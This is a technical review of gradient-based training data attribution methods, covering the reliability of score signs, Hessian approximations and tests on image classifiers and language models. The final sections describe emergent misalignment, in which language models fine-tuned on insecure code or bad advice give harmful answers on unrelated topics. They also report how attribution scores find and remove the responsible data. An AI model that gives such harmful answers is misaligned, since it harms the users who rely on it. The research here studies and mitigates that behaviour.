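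One illustration is a linear model in which every training example has its own feature and weight. The model also has a bias, a constant added to every prediction. If the examples' gradients for the bias add up to zero, the bias never moves from its starting value of zero, and we could drop it without changing the model. Yet because of the bias, any two examples with prediction errors e₁ and e₂ get a score of e₁e₂, even though they share no features.

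With squared error, the influence value here is exactly zero if we leave out the one direction with no curvature. Each example has its own weight, so deleting one doesn't affect how well the model can fit another. The inner product lacks the correction that removes the shared part.

To measure cancellation in real networks, Yeh and colleagues added up the lengths of all examples' gradients, multiplied by the step size, and divided by the distance the parameters actually moved. In a small network that classified news articles, this ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters, not counting word embeddings, were biases, but their gradients had a greater total length than those of all the other weights.

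They then deleted the examples with the highest or lowest TracIn scores for a test article and retrained. If the scores are right, deleting the highest should lower the model's prediction for the correct class, and deleting the lowest should raise it:

| Parameters used for the scores | Change after deleting the highest | Change after deleting the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All, including biases | −0.036 | +0.011 |
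| All except biases | −0.065 | +0.046 |
| First layer only | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Third layer only | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer only | −0.016 | −0.032 |

Leaving out the biases made both effects larger. With scores from the last layer alone, deleting the supposedly harmful examples made the prediction worse, so their scores, taken together, had the wrong sign. This is worrying for anyone who scores only the last layer, although the result comes from one small network. Yeh and colleagues add that the result may not apply when developers fine-tune only the last layer or when the model generates text.

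### Is the score far enough from zero?

The score for a validation set is the average of its examples' scores. If those scores vary a lot, a different validation set could give the opposite sign. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation of the examples' scores divided by the square root of the number of examples.

For example, suppose a training example's scores on 100 validation examples average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the average is 0.4 standard errors above zero, which is too close to zero to establish the sign. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, it would take (2 × 0.5/0.02)² = 2,500 validation examples for the average to be two standard errors from zero.

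Lengthening the training gradient multiplies the average score and its standard error by the same factor. An outlier with a score of −50 may therefore have a less certain sign than a well-fitted example with a score of −0.01.

The test needs separate validation scores, which are lost if we average the validation gradients first. To compute fewer scores, we can split the validation set at random into 20 equal groups, keep one average gradient per group, and divide the standard deviation of the 20 resulting scores by √20. Validation examples from the same document should stay in the same group, since they are not independent.

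Two standard errors is a weak threshold when there are many training examples. If 50,000 of them all had a true score of zero, we would still expect about 2,500 to pass. Because every score uses the same validation examples, the scores of similar training examples are also likely to be wrong together.

Compressing the gradients adds further error. A random projection to k numbers preserves inner products on average, but when two gradients are nearly at right angles, it adds an error of about 1/√k to their cosine. LESS projects gradients to 8,192 numbers, which gives an error of about 0.011. *TRAK* used 500 to 1,000 numbers for its TracIn scores, which gives an error of about 0.045 to 0.03. The cosines that Kitkana and Arora measured averaged 0.0075, so either projection could easily reverse the sign of a typical cosine.

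However precisely we measure a score, its sign can still be wrong because the Hessian is missing.

### When the validation gradient is nearly zero

All inner-product scores and influence values shrink towards zero as the validation gradient does. In the taxi model, the validation gradient reached zero after two steps, at θ = 1.5, so every ride had a score of zero even though three of the four had gradients longer than 1.

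In larger models, stopping training at the lowest validation loss has a milder effect. At that point, the validation gradient is roughly orthogonal to the average training gradient, so the scores average about zero, but individual scores can still be large.

Ye and colleagues studied the more extreme case by tuning a trained network on the validation set itself. They looked for a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the validation loss. The training data came from a version of CIFAR-10N with about 40% of the labels wrong. As tuning continued, the influence values of correctly labelled images shrank towards zero and became worse at identifying mislabelled ones. In the final comparison, the values did worse than guessing, with a mislabelled image scoring lower than a correctly labelled one only 41.5% of the time.

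They also prove an upper bound on the share of sign errors:

share of wrong signs ≤ exp(−2μ²/R²).

R is the highest validation loss within a small distance of the model's parameters. μ is the average estimated influence of either the truly helpful examples or the truly harmful ones, whichever is closer to zero. The bound on the share of wrong signs assumes that both averages have the right sign. If μ equals R, at most 13.5% of the signs are wrong. If μ falls to a tenth of R, the bound rises to 98% and guarantees almost nothing. Tuning on the validation set lowers R, which should tighten the bound, but it also shrinks μ.

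Ye and colleagues solve this by using the second-order change in validation loss, which remains when the gradient is zero. Their score, gᵀH_v⁻¹g, where H_v is the Hessian of the validation loss, ranked a mislabelled image as more disruptive than a correctly labelled one 96.5% of the time. But the score is never negative, because any small movement away from a minimum raises the validation loss. It therefore measures how much an example would disturb the model, and its sign can't separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

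An example can also have a high disturbance score without being harmful. At θ = 1.5, this score is 0.06 for ride A, 0.56 for ride B and 1 for each long ride, yet deleting one long ride and retraining leaves θ at 2 and the validation loss unchanged. The method seems better suited to finding wrong labels in large datasets than to estimating the effect of a deletion.

### Sign, order and magnitude in use

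Deleting every example with a negative score relies on the sign. This is the most fragile use of the scores, because many may be close to zero and because scores that average zero at the end of training always include some negative ones.

Deleting the worst 5% of examples uses the scores only to pick that group. If the cutoff is well below zero, uncertain signs near zero don't matter, and neither does a shift shared by all the scores, such as the one Adam can cause. Gradient length matters more, since examples with long gradients tend to fill both ends of the ranking. The method will also delete 5% of the dataset even if none of the examples are harmful.

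Predicting how much the loss will change requires the magnitude of the influence, which the inner product doesn't provide. Some other uses depend on the magnitude too, though less obviously. Yang and colleagues trained logistic regression models with each example weighted in proportion to the exponential of its score. When two scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring example gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other, but if all scores were ten times larger, it would get about 22,000 times the weight.

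Weighting by the inner product was tested as a defense against an attacker who altered the models' test inputs. Average accuracy across three datasets was 70.8% under attack with no defense, 77.4% with this weighting, and 74.0% with weighting by LiSSA's influence values. The inner products were therefore useful at their existing scale, but the test didn't measure whether their sizes matched the effects of deleting training examples.

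Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK can get influence values badly wrong and still pick out the most influential examples. TRAK treats a network as a linear model of its gradients, compresses them by random projection and applies a leave-one-out formula. Their main results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. They find that the linear approximation alone can cause errors as large as the influence.

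A training example influences the prediction for an identical test example much more than the prediction for an unrelated one, and the linear approximation preserves this gap. In a simulation with 200 parameters, the approximation overestimated both large and small influences by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.8. TRAK did not preserve the exact ranking, but strongly influential examples remained easy to tell from negligible ones.

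Too much compression makes strong and weak influences hard to tell apart. Projecting 200 parameters to k numbers shrinks strong influences in proportion to k/200, but weak ones only in proportion to the square root of k/200. Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones, so a ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true values, 1.42 with 150 numbers, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

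These results don't carry over directly to the inner product, because TRAK keeps a curvature matrix and the inner product doesn't. The inner product can therefore also be wrong for an example whose gradient lies in a flat direction. The comparison used absolute values, so a method could separate the two groups and still mix up strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples.

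## Tests of the sign on small models and image classifiers

To count sign errors, researchers need to know the correct sign for each example. Retraining without each example usually takes too much computation, so most tests compare scores with something easier to obtain, such as a more exact calculation or labels known to be wrong. A score can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

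### When retraining gives no clear sign

Retraining is noisy, so leaving out an example and retraining can give either sign. The correct sign is best defined as the sign of the leave-one-out effect averaged over many runs, but finding it can take a very large number of runs.

Suppose that deleting an example raises the validation loss by 0.0001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the runs are independent, comparing one run with the example to one without it gives the right sign only 50.3% of the time. About 80,000 runs of each kind are needed for the difference between their averages to be two standard errors from zero.

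Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this retraining noise on two very small datasets, one of 150 handwritten digits from three classes and one of 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained a small image classifier ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and saved five checkpoints near the end of each run. They then tested whether each training image's average effect on each test image differed from zero, and ran the same test on several scores.

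The table gives the average p-values. A low p-value, conventionally below 0.05, means that noise alone would rarely produce such a large average.

| Data and source of noise | Leave-one-out effect | Influence value | Inner-product score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs, starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
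| Photographs, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Most effects were too noisy to have a clear sign unless the task was easy and every run started from the same parameters. The effects were noisier in larger models. When only the data order varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects on the digits rose from 0.025 for the small classifier to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a much larger network in which the researchers trained only small added parts. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs of training and test images with stable effects, and they recommend relying on attribution scores only for such pairs.

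The p-values are only a rough guide, because the test compares each of the 50 models trained with an image to each of the 50 trained without it and treats the 2,500 differences as independent, although they come from only 100 models. The experiment also measured effects on single test images. Averaging over a validation set would smooth out the peculiarities of individual images, but not the variation in how well each training run went.

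The cosine score was much more stable than the effect it was meant to predict, and Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. In the digit experiment with varying starting parameters, none of the scores' averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. The inner-product score and the influence value correlated strongly with each other, once their opposite sign conventions are taken into account. Both correlated with the effect of one more training step on the example, as expected from the one-step argument for the inner product.

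Testing only the examples with the largest effects reduces the noise problem but doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with retraining for the 30 most influential training points in each of three settings, using image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Influence values still correlated poorly with the measured changes.

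### HYDRA's count of sign errors

*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) contains one of the few direct counts of sign errors. Throughout training, each time a step uses an example, the method adds the example's gradient, multiplied by the step size, to a running total for that example. It then takes the inner product of this total with the finished model's validation gradient.

Because HYDRA leaves out the Hessian, only the penalty on large parameters shrinks the total, and very slowly.

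In the taxi model's five-step run, HYDRA gives ride B a score of −0.78 after division by the number of rides, while the calculation with the Hessian gives −0.22. Both scores indicate that the ride is harmful, and the methods also agree in sign on the other three rides. TracIn's score for ride B was positive because TracIn uses the validation gradient at each step instead of the final one.

For the sign test, Chen and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network with 61,706 parameters, on Fashion-MNIST for 200 passes. They tracked 500 training images and compared two approximations with the calculation that includes the Hessian at every step. The results after the first 100 passes were:

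| Method | Sign errors | Rank correlation with the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 1.4% | 0.986 |
| Influence values | 13.0% | 0.820 |

HYDRA therefore got the sign wrong for about 7 of the 500 images, while influence values got it wrong for about 65. This is good evidence that leaving out the Hessian at each step changed few signs in this network. But the reference values were calculated, not measured by retraining the network without these images. HYDRA also uses the same training run and validation gradient as the reference, so we should expect some agreement. Bae and colleagues' retraining tests on the same kind of images favoured an accurate Hessian.

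The 13% error rate also doesn't measure the harm done by using an inverse Hessian. Chen and colleagues estimated their influence values by random sampling, which adds errors, and influence values describe only the area around the final parameters. The experiment can't separate these two causes of error.

The results also do not carry over to an inner-product score computed from the final model. Once a network fits an image well, the image's gradient can be close to zero, even if its gradients earlier in training added up to a large total. The final gradient can also point in a different direction from that total.

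Chen and colleagues prove a bound on HYDRA's error, but it is too loose to explain the low error rate. With a constant step size, the error in the estimated parameter shift is at most LM/λ, where L is the largest curvature, M is an upper limit on the size of the true shift, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. They set λ to 0.00002, so the bound is 50,000 times LM.

According to a second theorem, the error disappears over time if the step size shrinks exponentially. The proof appears mistaken, because it uses the larger step sizes of early training for later steps, which exaggerates how quickly the penalty erases old errors. In the experiment, the error levelled off instead of disappearing.

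HYDRA also did well at finding wrong labels. Chen and colleagues gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, discarded the 80% with the lowest HYDRA scores and retrained. Accuracy rose from 31% to 72%, compared with 42% when they chose the images by influence values. But on Fashion-MNIST with half the labels wrong, filtering with HYDRA gave 87.3% accuracy, no better than the 87.4% without filtering. In all these tests they knew what share of the labels was wrong, so they didn't need the sign of the scores to decide how many images to discard.

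In another test, they recorded only whether each training image's score was positive or negative for each of 1,000 validation images, then grouped training images with similar patterns of signs. On handwritten digits, the groups overlapped 97% with the true division into correct and wrong labels when the signs came from HYDRA, and about 70% when they came from influence values. The signs clearly contained information about the labels, but grouping by pattern can work even if many individual signs are wrong, as long as they are wrong consistently.

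### The inner product on two toy datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the final model's score, starting with data simple enough to plot. They generated 150 training points in two separate clusters, flipped the labels of 10 and trained a logistic regression. The inner-product scores and influence values agreed almost perfectly in both sign and ranking. Flipped points had negative values by both measures, and the others had positive or near-zero values.

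This seems to conflict with Koh and Liang's result on handwritten digits, where leaving out the Hessian made harmful 7s look helpful, even though they also used logistic regression. The data probably explain the difference. Each of the 150 points has only two features, and flipping a label roughly reverses the point's gradient, so the Hessian is unlikely to change the sign. The digits have hundreds of pixels, and the harmful 7s had correct labels, so the flat directions were more likely to change the sign.

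The other dataset, half-moons, consists of two interlocking crescents of points. Yang and colleagues used 200 training points, 20 of them with flipped labels, and a neural network with two layers of 32 hidden units. This time the influence values of the flipped points overlapped with those of the others, while the inner-product scores still separated them clearly. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors in the approximate inverse Hessian caused the overlap, which is plausible. The test shows that the inner product was better at finding flipped labels, but not which measure was closer to the leave-one-out effect, because they didn't retrain without individual points.

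A very similar experiment gave the opposite result. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) used 250 half-moon points, again with 20 flipped labels, and measured how often each method correctly classified a point as flipped or unflipped. The inner product from the final checkpoint was right for 82% of the points, and influence values with the exact Hessian were right for 90%. Both did worse than calling every point unflipped, which is right for 92%.

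This result probably arose because Chhabra and colleagues used the training set in place of a validation set. The average training gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so any nonzero scores come from incomplete training, and their signs mean little. A method would also get exactly 82% if it flagged 25 points and none of them had a flipped label. The result is a good reason to use separate validation data, but it provides little evidence about how well the gradient inner product works with such data.

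### Removing mislabelled images

The main evidence for the score comes from larger image datasets in which human annotators had made mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on three versions of CIFAR-10N with different shares of wrong labels, on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, and on Animal-10N. They removed the 5% of training images that each method rated most harmful, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on test images. The table shows the average of five runs for some of the methods, in percent:

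| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | Animal-10N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| TracIn | 90.48 | 88.09 | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.12 | 80.07 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| Inner-product score | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
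| Gradient length | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
| Dropout ensemble | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

The inner product did better on average than either method that uses an approximate inverse Hessian. This supports using it to find mislabelled images. But its lead over LiSSA comes entirely from CIFAR-100N. On the other four datasets, LiSSA was ahead by an average of 0.07 points.

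The experiment uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't test whether zero separates helpful images from harmful ones. The datasets with 40% wrong labels also contain about 20,000 mislabelled images, and the method removes only 2,500, so it could give most of the others the wrong sign and still do well.

What Yang and colleagues call Self-TracIn scores each example by the squared length of its gradient, which is the gradient's inner product with itself. This score is never negative and uses no validation data, so it can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Yet removing the images with the longest gradients worked slightly better on average than using the inner-product score. Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore come from finding images that the network fits badly, which doesn't require knowing the sign of their influence.

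Harm from wrong labels is also easy to detect, because wrong labels tend to produce long gradients that point away from those of correctly labelled images of the same object. Correctly labelled images that harm the model, like Koh and Liang's 7s, have neither feature, so they are harder to detect.

The choice of cutoff made little difference to accuracy. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 9% wrong labels, Yang and colleagues varied the share of images their ensemble removed from 2.5% to 10%, and accuracy stayed between 92.26% and 92.50%. Accuracy after removal is therefore not sensitive enough to locate the boundary between harmful and helpful images.

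With other networks, the plain score still raised accuracy but no longer ranked near the top. With a vision transformer, it raised average accuracy from 68.87% to 69.28% and ranked fifth of ten methods. With MLP-Mixer, a network built from simpler layers, it raised accuracy from 60.91% to 61.55% and ranked sixth, just behind EK-FAC and LiSSA.

The dropout ensemble had the highest average for all three networks. It makes five copies of the trained network, randomly sets some parameters to zero in each and averages the five scores. It isn't clear how this helps. Yang and colleagues report the same accuracies and standard deviations, to two decimal places, for dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on all four datasets. Setting half of a network's parameters to zero should change its gradients far more than setting 1% to zero, so the dropout rate may not have taken effect as intended.

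Yang and colleagues also applied the scores to goals other than accuracy on ordinary test data. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on three tasks, they ranked the examples by combined influence on accuracy and fairness and removed the worst 5%, so this experiment again tests a ranking. They measured fairness by whether predictions changed when a text referred to a different demographic group. The ensemble improved both accuracy and fairness on all three tasks, while LiSSA improved one at the expense of the other on two of them.

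In their test of defenses against altered inputs, they also tried flipping the labels of the most harmful training examples instead of reweighting the data. Average accuracy under attack rose from 70.8% to 78.4% with the inner product, about the same as with EK-FAC and above the 76.0% with LiSSA. On one of the three datasets, accuracy under attack exceeded the original model's accuracy without an attack. Flipping the labels evidently changed more than the model's resistance to attack, so the result is hard to interpret as a test of influence.

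### Harmful examples as gradient outliers

Chhabra and colleagues extend the use of gradient length and drop the validation gradient. They argue that most training examples help a trained model, so the few harmful ones should have unusual gradients that ordinary outlier detection should find. One of their methods flags the longest gradients. Another, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients into groups at random and flags those that end up alone after a few splits.

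On the half-moons, these methods correctly classified 96% to 98% of the points. They also worked on real labelling errors. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, removing the 5% of images with the longest gradients raised accuracy from 82.27% to 84.20%. Choosing which images to remove by their inner product with the training gradient gave 83.38%.

A training example with an unusual gradient isn't necessarily harmful. In the trained taxi model, only rides A and B have nonzero gradients, and they stand out equally, but one is helpful and the other harmful. Chhabra and colleagues accept that their approach may be less useful for clean data. They also tried a version that treats validation examples as normal, which gives it some information about the goal.

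The half-moon results also show that finding wrong labels and improving a model are different tasks. Flagging the longest gradients was the best way to find flipped labels, correctly sorting 98% of points into flipped and unflipped, but accuracy after retraining fell from 90% to 87%. The isolation forest sorted 96% correctly and raised accuracy to 96%. The test set has only 100 points, so the drop is three test points and could be retraining noise.

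Comparisons between methods are meaningful only within one paper, because differences between training setups can affect accuracy more than these methods improve it. Yang and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues list the same main training settings for ResNet-34, but before any removal their accuracies on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N were 85.66% and 82.27%, respectively. This 3.4-point gap is larger than the improvement from any method on this dataset in either paper.

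### Evidence for a more accurate Hessian

Although a method that ignores the Hessian can beat methods that approximate it, Hong and colleagues found that more faithful approximations gave better influence scores. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits and networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training data. Averaging over 50 runs removes much of the retraining noise that makes single deletions hard to study.

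They then added up the influence values for each half and checked how well the totals predicted the ranking of the retrained models' results. They simplified the full Hessian in four stages, ending with K-FAC, which resembles EK-FAC but lacks its eigenvalue correction.

The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total loss of predictive quality between the full Hessian and K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units:

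| Simplification | 10 training passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused most of the performance loss, even though it accounted for less than 4% of the total approximation error. Later, the other simplifications mattered more. The methods also differed less as training approached convergence, so an accurate Hessian helped most with under-trained models, the ones on which Yang and colleagues warn against using the inner product.

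These results are compatible with the success of the inner product on mislabelled images, because the inner product can beat a poor estimate of the inverse Hessian without being better than the inverse itself. Yang and colleagues compared it with rough estimates of the inverse in a large network, on a task where the length of an image's gradient is already informative. Hong and colleagues used much more accurate inverses and asked how well the influence values predict retraining.

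Hong and colleagues didn't test the inner product or count signs. Their results suggest that the inner product would predict retraining outcomes less well than K-FAC does, because replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix discards even more information. But a cruder approximation once did slightly better than a more accurate one (the −2% in the table), so the inner product's ranking needs a direct test.

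## Tests of the score on language models

Most tests of gradient scores on language models check whether the top-ranked training examples are relevant to what the model produces. Few check whether examples with negative scores do harm, so a score can pass even if many of its signs are wrong.

In an early comparison in 2023, Grosse and colleagues tested gradient inner products and EK-FAC influence values on several small networks, including a small language model. They compared both scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the target that influence values matched best in Bae and colleagues' tests. EK-FAC came closer than the inner products did. This was good evidence for including the Hessian, but it didn't test how well either score predicts the effect of deletion.

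For large models they had no such reference and judged the top-ranked texts by reading them. Later results on facts were discouraging even for scores that include curvature. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found texts supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that their method, TrackStar, retrieved such texts less well than BM25, which searches by matching words.

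### Training with and without a grammatical feature

Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance by controlling the models' training data. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical features, they trained one model on the whole dataset and another without the sentences containing the feature. If only the first model prefers a correct sentence to an incorrect one, it probably learned that preference from the removed sentences, so a good score should rank those sentences highly.

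The study compared three scores. GradSim is the cosine score computed from compressed gradients at the end of training. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of each compressed gradient with itself. K-FAC is the simpler version of EK-FAC. All three divide by gradient length, so they differ mainly in how they treat curvature.

The table shows what share of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the feature, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

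| Feature | Example, with the incorrect version in brackets | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few (all) cars | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not (I'm) playing anymore | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

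GradSim was the weakest of the three methods on three of the four features, though Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest. On question word order, it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar. K-FAC was best on all four features, which is fairly strong evidence that curvature helps to find relevant text. But the team trained each model only once, and the negation results come from just 33 test sentences.

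The low figures for reflexive pronouns are partly due to a strict definition of relevance. BM25 found sentences with the right pronoun every time, since the two test sentences differ only in that word. The gradient scores also rank other kinds of sentence highly, and some of these may have helped the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but training on it could still make a model more likely to predict "himself" after "the boy hurt".

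They also tested facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They removed the sentences that mention both names and, for less common names, also those that mention only one. TrackStar did best, K-FAC was close behind and GradSim was again the weakest. For every score, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names.

The test itself was less reliable for facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned 261 facts that the filtered one had not, and the filtered one had learned 158 that the full model had not. Many of the 261 differences may therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences. If so, even a perfect score would not rank those sentences highly for those facts.

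### Comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one

The percentages above come from a contrast between two scores. For each training sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted its score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. With plain inner products, this is

contrast = v₊ᵀg − v₋ᵀg = (v₊ − v₋)ᵀg,

where v₊ and v₋ are the gradients of the loss on the correct and incorrect sentences. The subtraction removes whatever the two gradients share, such as the effect of learning ordinary English. With cosines it does so only approximately, because each gradient is first scaled to length 1.

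The contrast also changes what the sign means. If a training sentence scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.28 for the incorrect one, the contrast is +0.02. Training on the training sentence makes both sentences more likely, but the correct one slightly more so. If the scores are 0.28 and 0.30, the contrast is negative even though the training sentence still makes the correct sentence more likely.

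On average, training sentences with the feature should have a higher contrast than those without it. GradSim failed this test for words that need a negation, and both GradSim and K-FAC failed it for reflexive pronouns. Yet in the largest model, about a third of the ten sentences GradSim ranked highest for negation contained the right kind of word. The top of a ranking can therefore be useful even when the relevant sentences don't score higher on average than the rest.

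For negation and pronouns, K-FAC found far fewer relevant sentences when it used only the correct sentence. For the other two features and for facts, leaving out the incorrect sentence made little difference. Someone studying an ordinary answer from a language model usually has no matching incorrect version, so the figures for negation and pronouns are probably too optimistic for everyday use.

Sindlinger and colleagues came closest to testing negative scores when they ranked training sentences by how much each should *harm* the incorrect sentence. This found fewer relevant sentences than ranking by how much each should help the correct sentence. They explain that a correct sentence is a single target, whereas an incorrect one is one of many possible mistakes, and few training sentences count specifically against it. They report this ranking only for K-FAC and TrackStar, and they didn't retrain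 without the supposedly harmful sentences.

### Why normalising favours very short texts

In the Wikipedia experiment, 22% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of them mentioned one of the names in the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing by gradient length, although they did not test K-FAC without that step.

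A simple model shows how cosine scores could favor shorter texts. Suppose each token in a text contributes a gradient of length 1, these gradients are all at right angles to each other, and only the one for the Buenos Aires token has a positive inner product, r, with a validation gradient of length 1. If we add up the token losses, the text's inner product with the validation gradient is r regardless of its length. But the gradient of a text with n tokens has length √n, so its cosine score is r/√n. If two texts each mention the city once, one with 4 tokens scores r/2 and one with 25 tokens, about the average sentence length in this Wikipedia data, scores r/5, so the shorter text ranks higher.

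If we average the losses instead of adding them, the inner product is r/n, which favours short texts even more. In that case, normalising reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. This may be why normalising helped in LESS, where short answers had large gradients. The bias affects the order of the texts but not the sign of any score.

### Bad advice and retraining over 12 seeds

Sindlinger and colleagues trained their models from scratch. For fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, they cite *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), a workshop paper in which Jaburi and colleagues found that the identity matrix and EK-FAC often give matching results. A conference submission with the same title is listed as withdrawn in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026). A later study by several of the same people gives more detail.

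Both studies concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong advice, makes it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers studying this take the validation gradient from harmful behaviour instead of ordinary validation data. Training on an example with a high score should then make such behaviour more likely, and training on one with a negative score should make it less likely.

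Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, and another model rated how well each answer fitted human values. They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question. Good and bad answers therefore count in opposite directions, and much of what they have in common cancels, as in the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences.

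They scored the training examples with cosines at the end of fine-tuning and with EK-FAC, then removed part of the data and retrained 12 times, using four starting points and three data orders. On the career advice, the results were:

| Examples removed | Share of answers that were misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
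| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

The cosine and EK-FAC had similar effects across all three datasets, with EK-FAC slightly ahead. This is some of the best evidence for leaving out the Hessian, because it comes from repeated retraining rather than from how the top-ranked texts look. Scores from different seeds of the same model were also fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated.

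Removing the low-scoring examples made the model worse, so they seem to have been protective in this mixture. But fine-tuning on low-scoring examples alone produced a misaligned model.

The taxi model shows how both can be true. Training on ride A alone raises θ from 0 to 1. In the full dataset, however, ride A keeps θ lower, since deleting it raises θ from 2 to 2.11. If θ represents the amount of misalignment, a mild example of bad advice can likewise make the original model more misaligned but reduce misalignment in a model that is also learning from worse examples. The example's gradient at the end of training reflects the second effect.

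The results don't seem to come from the remaining examples taking up more of the training. Paulo and colleagues didn't repeat these examples in the main test, so the model saw each one no more often than before. When they did repeat examples to keep the number of steps constant, the results barely changed. Their experiment therefore supports the low end of the ranking as well as the high end, which few other studies do. It doesn't test zero as a dividing line, because they removed a fixed share of the data.

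To test the middle of the ranking, they also split the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained on one group at a time. Training on the lowest-scoring group led to a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points lower than training on a random tenth, and training on the highest-scoring group led to a rate about 20 points higher. Between these groups, misalignment generally rose with the score, though not at every step.

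### Does short training explain the agreement?

The two scores may agree because fine-tuning is short and, according to the training-length formula, the Hessian matters little early in training. TracIn beat influence values in Bae and colleagues' three-pass test, which fits this explanation.

Paulo and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 370 steps, while Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model needed at least 340,000, more than 900 times as many. Both used versions of Adam with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0001 and then fell steadily to zero, so the sum of the learning rates is also more than 900 times as large for the longer run.

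Neither study tested this hypothesis. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam. Paulo and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices, whose curvatures may differ less than those of a whole network. Removing 20% of the data takes out 1,180 examples at once, so the cosine and EK-FAC could score many single examples differently and still select groups whose removal has similar effects.

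A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model for increasing lengths of time and compare both scores with the effects of removing examples. If short training explains the agreement, the cosine should gradually become less accurate relative to the other score as training gets longer.

### Separating insecure from secure code

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers it causes. It used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Its score compares each example's compressed gradient with those of harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure code. The score has no curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of the network.

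They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the secure code tends to score higher:

| Model that computed the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
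| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

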